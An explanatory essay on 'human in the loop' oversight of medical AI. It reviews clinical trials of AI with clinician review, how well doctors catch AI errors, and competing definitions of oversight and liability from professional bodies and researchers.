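Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the follow-up results are important. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of a fifth or more in the AI group.

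At least one radiologist read every scan, so a human was always in the loop. But the trial compared whole screening arrangements and had no group in which software read the scans alone. We therefore can't determine from it how much of the benefit came from radiologists catching the software's mistakes and how much came from the software flagging what they would have missed.

In Kenya, Penda Health reversed the roles, so that the AI checked the clinician. Penda runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its tool, AI Consult. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews it in the background and returns one of three colours:

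- Green means that it has no concerns.
- Yellow means that there is advice, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but can leave the decision as it is.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors who knew nothing about the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

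| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters saw only the written record, so part of the improvement may be in how clinicians documented visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

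Penda's clinicians did not respond to good warnings automatically. They had to request advice from an earlier version of the tool, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. At first, clinicians who saw the new version's red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. Penda then sent coaches to the clinics and told each clinician how they compared with their peers, and the tool's effect grew. Clinicians also found it awkward to go back if a warning arrived after they had explained the treatment to the patient.

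This arrangement avoids some of the problems of reviewing a draft. The clinician does the work before the AI comments, and a specific warning shows them where to look again. If the AI misses an error, care is usually no worse than it would have been without the AI. The clinician and the AI are still not fully independent, since the AI works from what the clinician has written. It may flag a missing temperature but not one that was recorded incorrectly.

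There is also evidence that human review can remove most serious errors from drafts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical records, cites a study in which human review cut the proportion of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Professional transcriptionists edited those notes before the doctors signed them, so the figures do not show how well doctors would have done alone. The paper also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that speed, 20 notes would take an hour and a half.

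Doctors also do not always absorb what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. Either the doctors kept to their own reasoning or the chatbot had little to add to it, but the test cannot show which.

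### Google's overseeing doctors

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. Afterwards it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a further consultation.

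Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. They repeated each scenario with the AI, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restriction. The 20 overseeing doctors did not know who had conducted each interview. Other doctors then judged the results, including the notes before and after editing.

These judges rated the overall quality favourably in 68 per cent of scenarios when the AI did the interview, 43 per cent when nurse practitioners and physician assistants did it, and 35 per cent when early-career doctors did it. Reviewing the AI's work took doctors about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study.

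The overseeing doctors' edits contributed little to that quality, at least as far as the diagnosis was concerned.

| Who did the interview | Scenarios, out of 60, in which editing improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| AI | 4 |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 10 |
| Early-career doctor | 12 |

In 13 scenarios, editing made the AI's diagnosis worse. But overseers consistently corrected details that the AI had invented, and they improved its plans for follow-up. The judges still thought the doctor had failed to edit the AI's message appropriately in 43 per cent of scenarios.

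Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, offer several explanations. The overseers had no training in this unfamiliar task, and they may have had different readers in mind from the judges. The pattern could also be partly regression towards the mean, because an unusually good draft has more room to get worse than better. None of these explanations makes the edits more accurate, but some suggest that training or a better screen could help.

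### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found an early sign of this problem when access to a language model hardly helped doctors diagnose written cases. The 50 doctors had an hour to work on up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for doctors who could use the model and 74 per cent for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

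The gap between AI and doctors has since grown. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 per cent for the system and 47 per cent for the doctors.

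Microsoft compared doctors with the AI but did not test them as its reviewers. We can still use the emergency figures to work out what would happen if one of these doctors reviewed 1,000 of the AI's diagnoses, assuming for simplicity that the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 376 | 424 |
| AI wrong | 94 | 106 |

A doctor who overrode the AI whenever they disagreed would correct 94 of its errors and introduce 424 new ones. Accuracy would fall from 80 per cent to the doctor's 47 per cent. In reality, doctors and AI probably find many of the same cases difficult, so the doctor would correct even fewer errors.

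To improve on the AI, the doctor has to recognise which of their disagreements are the AI's mistakes. That is difficult if both have the same facts and the AI usually interprets them better. The doctor's confidence is a poor guide, because the doctor may feel equally sure in all 518 cases where only the doctor or the AI is right.

Checking an AI is much easier when the doctor has information the AI lacks. The doctor may have felt a lump that nobody recorded, noticed that the scan belongs to another patient, or learned that the patient will refuse the recommended treatment. In Microsoft's cases, the doctors and the AI gathered information in the same way, so the doctors had no such advantage. A hospital could ask doctors who override an accurate system to record the fact they relied on. If they have none, another test or a specialist's opinion may be more useful than an override.

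A human reviewer may also limit the damage if the AI breaks down. In the heart-sound trial, participants scored about 9 points lower than the AI when it worked well and 58 points higher when it was always wrong. If those were the only two conditions, human review would raise average accuracy only if the AI were broken for more than about 13 per cent of cases. A hospital should detect a total failure long before it affects that many cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than doctors to detect failures, because they can monitor results across many patients.

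Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists areas in which language models reportedly outperform doctors, including gathering information, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. In such tasks, requiring a doctor to approve every output may make care less accurate, unless the doctor adds information or rarely makes changes without good reason. The requirement may still be useful because a patient may want a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it, which a doctor can do without being the better diagnostician.

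### What laboratory studies leave out

Researchers plant far more errors than a good product would make. The AI was wrong in 4 of 18 messages, 12 of the last 40 mammograms, half the cases given to one group in Pakistan and half the heart sounds. People tend to miss more of what they are watching for when it is rare, so clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than in these experiments. Fatigue and interruptions would reduce that share further.

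Other differences could make clinicians look worse in the laboratory than they are. Their mistakes there do not hurt anyone. They often can't examine the patient, look up an old result or ask a colleague. They also have little time to learn how a new product behaves, although the heart-sound trial suggests that experience with a product can create misplaced trust.

The tasks are also simpler than clinical work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor is still collecting information when the AI makes its suggestion, so a wrong suggestion could change which questions the doctor asks.

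These experiments involved few people and few errors. Twenty doctors and four faulty messages are too few to establish a miss rate for all AI messages, and a fifth, more obvious error might have changed the average considerably. The results also vary. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, ten studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which the Pakistani trial used, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

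Trials in real clinics avoid many of these problems, but they seldom record how many AI errors the clinicians caught. A hospital could measure this by planting a few errors in routine work and withdrawing them before they reach a patient. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Their X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag, then display a notice that it was a test.

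## Definitions proposed by professional bodies and researchers, 2019 to 2026

By 2026 doctors and legal scholars were objecting in print that a common definition of "human in the loop" left clinicians answerable for software they could not reliably check. Medical Brief writes that most frameworks for medical AI, including one from the doctors' defence organisation Medical Protection, emphasise outputs that a clinician supervises, validates and finally signs off. The dispute is over how often the clinician who signs, such as an endocrinologist signing a thyroid report, has also supervised and validated the output.

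### The complaint in the medical journals

In the *BMJ* article that supplied the thyroid example, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe for patients. Clinicians who are already short of time have to care for the patient while also detecting errors in software whose workings they can't see.

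The EU's AI Act requires only that overseers be able to set an AI output aside, and the WHO proposes supervision at chosen points. The article therefore overstates the rules when it adds that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. But many hospitals use prior review even where no rule requires it, so their clinicians have much the same burden as they would under such a rule.

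That burden depends on the software. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device. Toro-Tobon and colleagues contrast it with risk scores that hospitals build for their own emergency departments and with general-purpose chatbots in primary care, which are often unregulated. A clinician using these tools may be the first person outside the developer to look for errors, and may have the least information for finding them.

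Price (2026), who also co-wrote the paper by Crootof and colleagues, makes a similar argument from law in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*. Price divides responsibility for governing medical AI between central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that installs a product, and the clinician who uses it. The clinician presumably knows the patient and the hospital, and so can judge whether the software suits both. Price finds that clinicians are poorly prepared for this task and, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), wants policymakers to rely less on clinicians to do it.

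In *Who's Really in the Loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that some errors are invisible in any single review, however careful. They regard human-in-the-loop oversight as more "symbolic reassurance" than protection, partly because AI can harm people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a lone reviewer is unlikely to notice the pattern. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who coordinates the health information network HIFA, reproduces the viewpoint's summary and some extracts.

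Suppose the thyroid software misses 5 per cent of cancers in most patients but 15 per cent in one small group. For an endocrinologist who sees five cancers a year in that group, the software would miss about one every 16 months instead of one every four years. Neither rate would look strange to one doctor. In a network of hospitals with 400 such cancers a year, it would miss about 60 instead of 20, and an analyst could easily detect the difference.

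Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, examines software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients too low. Doctors reviewed many of the referrals, but Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

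Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. A community board could act on the 60 missed cancers only if someone had counted them. In the 2023 survey by Nong and colleagues, fewer than half of the US hospitals that used predictive models had checked them for bias.

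The *Lancet* viewpoint also describes oversight that assumes a human is always available as unrealistic and "possibly risk-enhancing" in poorer countries, where clinicians may have very large numbers of patients.

### The moral crumple zone

The complaint that doctors take the blame for machines draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes it as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. The examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the blame went to operators who had only partial control of what happened. DiNapoli's example of the USS *John S. McCain* also illustrates the idea.

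Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to the death of a pedestrian in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car hit her as she crossed a road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her |
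| 1.5 | The software first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The software warned the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

The warning came 0.2 seconds ahead, about as long as a person takes to react. Uber's developers had not programmed the software to recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing anything from the driver. Uber expected the driver to keep hands and feet just off the controls. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

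The driver bore some of the blame, but a person at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if their fault is treated as the whole explanation and nobody has to change the software or the job.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That clause would have protected the developer even if a doctor had no real chance of catching the error.

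### Why a clinician may still be needed

People who accept this criticism may still want a clinician to be responsible. The American Medical Association (AMA) framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists duties that the AMA expects doctors to keep as technology improves, including making decisions with patients, fitting the evidence to a patient's circumstances and goals, and being accountable for the result. The AMA has an interest in this conclusion because it represents doctors, but its reasons deserve separate consideration.

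One reason is consent. A patient with a suspicious nodule needs to know what a biopsy involves and what might happen if they wait six months instead, and someone has to find out which risk the patient would rather take. This calls for a conversation before the biopsy, but it doesn't require the endocrinologist to check the software's grade.

A better reason for the endocrinologist to check the grade is that they may have context the software lacks, such as a record of an earlier neck operation. But Microsoft's diagnostic study suggests that a doctor without such extra information may only make an accurate system worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, raises the same problem, noting that AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. It acknowledges that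 such tasks are only part of clinical practice.

In his original 2009 version of what health computing specialists call the fundamental theorem of informatics, Charles Friedman claimed only that a person with a computer does better than the same person without one. These results seem to contradict the theorem, but he made no claim about a computer working alone.

If the software and the endocrinologist both miss a cancer, the patient also needs someone to tell them, investigate and put things right, though not necessarily the person who signed the report. Agyei distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and proposes assigning duties for each stage of a system's life. On this view, the endocrinologist could answer to a licensing board for their own conduct while the hospital or developer compensated the patient for harm from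 a faulty product.

None of this specifies what the endocrinologist should do when they think the nodule is benign but the software doesn't classify it that way. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) call such disagreements a "particularly thorny issue" in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

### AMIA's four loops

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for people who work with health data and software, has tried to define "human in the loop" more precisely. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* on AI in decision support calls the term "widely endorsed but poorly defined". AMIA credits that judgement, and parts of its own scheme, to a 2026 editorial in the journal *NEJM AI*. AMIA does not appear to have adopted the proposed positions.

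AMIA asks which loop people mean, and distinguishes four.

| Loop | What AMIA wants to know | Example with the thyroid software |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether clinicians and patients help to design and refine the tool | Endocrinologists ask for the grade to stay hidden until they have recorded their own |
| Clinical | Who prompts the tool, who reads the output, and whether they accept, change or override it | An endocrinologist rewrites a draft report |
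| Governance | Who approves the tool, for what use and on what evidence | A hospital committee allows it for adults only |
| Learning | Who monitors the tool, audits it and manages updates | An analyst finds that it performs worse with a new scanner |

The learning loop most closely resembles an engineering control loop, because people measure the system's results and use them to correct what it does next. A human decides about each patient only in the clinical loop.

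With these terms, a patient could ask a hospital which loop it means. A committee's approval of the software is a much weaker assurance than an endocrinologist looking at the patient's scan. But the scheme also gives hospitals more ways to use the phrase "human in the loop", because humans could still be in the design, governance and learning loops even if the software booked biopsies with nobody watching.

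Under AMIA's diagram for the same proposal, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, that clinic would be "human-out-of-the-loop" because the AI acts without human review. AMIA therefore uses "loop" for both approval of a single action and supervision over a product's whole life.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) does not think a clinician's check is enough. Clinicians train in medicine, not computing, so they may not understand the software well enough to know when to override it. AMIA wants developers to disclose where their training data came from and, as drug companies do, to label each product with the uses it suits and those it doesn't. It also wants humans to review the system's explanations and documentation, rather than leaving that entirely to a second AI.

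AMIA is most concerned about software that keeps learning after a hospital installs it. Such software could give two patients with identical nodules different grades a month apart. An endocrinologist who had learned the software's weaknesses might be looking for the wrong ones a few months later.

The proposal is less convincing on risk. AMIA would reserve the strictest regulation for software that acts by itself, and describes software that works through a clinician as "generally seen as lower risk". But if "clinician checks output" is not enough, as AMIA also says, then having an endocrinologist check the thyroid software's output doesn't make the software low-risk. To justify a lower rating, a developer would have to show how many of the software's errors endocrinologists catch, and AMIA doesn't ask for that number.

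### The AMA's billing categories

The AMA has defined the doctor's role once for billing and again for policy, in terms that do not match. It publishes the codes that US doctors use to bill for services, and in 2022 it added a classification of AI to them:

- Assistive software detects something relevant without analysing it, for example by outlining a nodule.
- Augmentative software analyses or measures what it finds, for example by grading the nodule.
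- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

A doctor still has to interpret and report the results of assistive and augmentative software. The AMA divided autonomous software into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, which a doctor must act on before they take effect. At level II, it starts diagnosis or treatment and gives the doctor an alert or a chance to override it. At level III, it starts diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

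A thyroid program that decided on a biopsy and then waited for the endocrinologist to order it would be autonomous at level I, but it would have a human in the loop by the definitions used here. The codes describe what work a doctor does so that insurers can decide what to pay for, and they do not measure how well the doctor does it.

### The AMA's policies on judgement and liability

In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls it an "augmenting tool". Assistive and augmentative software are separate categories in the billing codes, but in these policies both words mean only that a doctor decides.

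The June policies also cover insurers. The AMA opposes AI that replaces a doctor's review of coverage decisions, even if the AI is only semi-autonomous. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and sources behind a refusal, and it wants audits every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said insurers should also disclose whether a qualified doctor reviewed the decision. The AMA did not define a review, so an insurer might report one even if the doctor had spent only 1.2 seconds on the refusal, as ProPublica reported of Cigna.

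In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents. Bruce (2026) reports that it requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. This wording allows an AI to make decisions once it has met that requirement, which the June wording seems to rule out.

A second framework that month divided responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations. The AMA argued that doctors cannot be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of its development and deployment is beyond their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can leave a hospital or doctor to pay for harm that a vendor's product caused.

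In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants organisations that require staff to use a product to be held responsible for its harmful errors, and AI companies to carry enough liability insurance. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results or an out-of-date diagnosis, and whose inputs the doctor may have no way to verify. The request extends the AMA's position, set out in its 2023 principles, that doctors' liability for AI should be limited.

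The AMA can, without contradiction, ask for doctors to have the final judgement and for others to pay when a product is defective. But much would then depend on what "as intended" means. If the thyroid software's manual requires endocrinologists to examine every image before they sign, one who signs drafts unread is not using it as intended and would lose the protection, which seems fair. But a developer could also write a manual that requires a complete second reading of every scan, knowing that no clinic has time for it. Nearly every doctor would then be misusing the product and would again be liable.

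Hospitals generally think developers should be responsible for monitoring their products' performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Four conditions for the person who reviews

In an article in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. Reviewers must know the system and have enough time to consider its output, the authority to disagree with it, and a practical way to step in. Van de Sande and colleagues say hospitals should secure these conditions at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, and not rely on individual vigilance.

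For the thyroid software, the endocrinologist would have to know which nodules it grades badly and have time to open the images. They would also need an employer who accepts overrides and a screen that lets them change the grade instead of only releasing or withholding the report. A hospital can check all of this by testing staff on the software's limitations, logging how long images stay open, and having someone attempt an override on a practice case.

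The four conditions describe what a reviewer needs but not how well the reviewer will do. In the Pakistani trial, doctors had AI training, more than 12 minutes per case and freedom to ignore the chatbot, but they still did worse when its advice contained errors. A general course arguably doesn't teach doctors one system's particular faults, but the trial still suggests that a hospital could come close to meeting all four conditions and let many errors through.

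Chiodo and colleagues cite a different set of four conditions from Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), who consider them necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. This list covers motives, which van de Sande and colleagues leave out. For example, an insurer's doctor with a target for refusals might have knowledge, time, authority and a working override button, but not want to use the button.

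### Authorisation of each action

Liu and Liu classify actions by who authorises them. In the thyroid clinic, displaying a guideline would be A0, and recommending a biopsy would be A1. Preparing a biopsy order for the endocrinologist to confirm would be A2, and booking the biopsy within agreed limits would be A3. Managing the patient's follow-up over several years and adapting it as results came in would be A4.

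Up to A2, the software can release an order only after a person has given explicit, informed authorisation for that specific case. Someone who signs 50 orders without reading them has given explicit authorisation, but it is hardly informed. The clinic would then be running an A3 system in practice while calling it A2, without having gathered the evidence that delegation requires.

Liu and Liu propose that the clinic keep two records. The first, an automation scope of practice, lists what the software may do and under what conditions. Its name comes from the rules on what each health profession may do. The second, an autonomy safety case, links those permissions to evidence from the clinic itself and lists the remaining risks.

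If the supporting conditions fail, the clinic should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For instance, the software might be allowed to book biopsies only while a nurse watches the list. When the nurse is away, the clinic would downgrade booking to A2, and the orders would wait for a doctor.

Liu and Liu have applied their scale to documented systems and invented scenarios. They acknowledge that independent researchers still have to find out whether different people would assign the same level to the same product, and how the extra work would affect patient care. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a clinic with safe A2 software is not obliged to move to A3.

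### Whether the human's answers change the result

Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop setups as trivial monitoring, endpoint action or involved interaction, based on whether the human's answers can change the output and how often the machine queries the human. They recommend that law and design aim for involved interaction where possible.

Suppose the thyroid software prompted the endocrinologist to enter whether the nodule was solid, whether its edges were irregular, and whether the patient had a family history of thyroid cancer, and ran some analysis after each answer. The endocrinologist would supply information the software lacked and see which factors it was using at each point. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as breaking one large black box into several smaller ones.

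The formal class does not show how manageable the task is. A machine could ask 20 yes-or-no questions, which a person can answer. It could instead put every combination of answers in one list and let the person choose at the end. That would make it an endpoint action, but the list would have 2²⁰ (about a million) options, too many for a person to read.

The class describes what a human could do, and people may do less in practice. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case this way. In their reading, a bank employee who could decide on a loan was formally performing an endpoint action, but the court treated the employee much like a trivial monitor because banks nearly always followed a poor score.

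To cover such failures, they add five categories of things that can go wrong. The thyroid clinic could have all of them.

| Where the failure lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Machine | The software misgrades a rare type of nodule |
| Workflow | The clinic allows one minute per report |
| Interface | The screen shows a percentage and no image |
| Human | The endocrinologist is tired or defers to the software |
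| Outside pressures | Managers expect the software to shorten the waiting list |

Trivial monitoring is especially prone to human failure because a person with little to do becomes tired or complacent. An endpoint action concentrates the risk at one screen, where a poor display can mislead the only person who decides. Involved interaction gives the human the most power, but roles can be unclear, and many small exchanges can look like engagement without changing much.

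A long exchange between an endocrinologist and the software also makes blame harder to assign. When the endocrinologist approves a finished grade, an investigator can see what the software produced and what the human did with it. After a long exchange, the investigator has a better record of how the grade was reached but may not know which answer made it wrong. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

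They suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the cases of workers who had inhaled asbestos at several employers and could not prove whose fibres had caused their cancer. It made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. The same approach would divide the cost of a missed thyroid cancer between the developer, the hospital and the endocrinologist.

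Under the precedent, patients would lose part of their compensation if one party could not pay. Parliament changed the rule for that cancer within months, so that a victim could recover the whole sum from any one responsible employer.

### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Which loop | What the human must do | Whether a hospital can measure it | If nobody really reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
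| Clinician sign-off | One output | Supervise, validate and sign | The signature, but not the validation | Not covered |
| AMIA | Design, clinical, governance and learning | Bring the right expertise, with power to act | Who did what, from records | Partly covered, through monitoring |
| AMA billing codes | One billed service | Interpret and report, unless the software is autonomous | Whether a report exists | Not covered |
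| AMA policies of 2026 | Patient care and insurers' decisions | Make the final judgement | Little, without a definition of review | Partly covered, through audits |
| Van de Sande and colleagues | The system's whole life | Have knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene | Each condition, but not its effect | Partly covered, by removing causes |
| Liu and Liu | One action in one workflow | Give informed authorisation, up to A2 | The level, if assessors agree on it | Covered: withhold, downgrade or suspend |
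| Chiodo and colleagues | One run of the human and machine together | Give answers that can change the output | The set-up, by analysing its design | Covered as a type of failure, with no set response |

None of these definitions sets a minimum share of errors that the human must catch. Liu and Liu's definition comes closest, because a safety case for the thyroid software could include results from tests that plant errors among its drafts.

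### Where they conflict

In the clinic where the software books biopsies, a nurse can cancel them but not change them, and a committee audits the results. AMIA's diagram puts the nurse on the loop, while its four loops include both the nurse and the committee. Liu and Liu would grade the booking A3. In billing terms, it resembles autonomous software at level II, and it would probably be unacceptable under the AMA's June policies. Chiodo and colleagues would call the nurse a trivial monitor. The arrangement could satisfy van de Sande and colleagues if the nurse had the training, time and authority to cancel the right bookings.

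Some of these differences are only in wording, but others would change what a hospital does. Chiodo and colleagues want the machine to consult the human more often, and van de Sande and colleagues want the human to have enough time. If the thyroid software asked five questions that took 20 seconds each, every nodule would take another 100 seconds. A clinic with 60 nodules a day would have to spend an extra hour and 40 minutes a day or give each question less thought.

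The trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues propose between explanation and responsibility would also be a problem for the AMA and AMIA, which want transparent AI and clear responsibility. But the trade-off may be less strict than Chiodo and colleagues think. If the thyroid software always gives the same result for the same answers, an investigator can rerun the case and change one answer at a time, or test all 32 combinations of the five yes-or-no answers. This would work less well for a long conversation with a language model, whose questions may change with every answer.

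Professional bodies and researchers also differ on who should be able to stop a system. The AMA wants doctors to lead, AMIA gives authority to institutional bodies, and Abulibdeh and colleagues would let communities suspend AI that harms them. If the thyroid software missed more cancers in one neighbourhood but saved the clinic's doctors several hours a week, the clinic and the neighbourhood's residents might well disagree about whether to keep using it.
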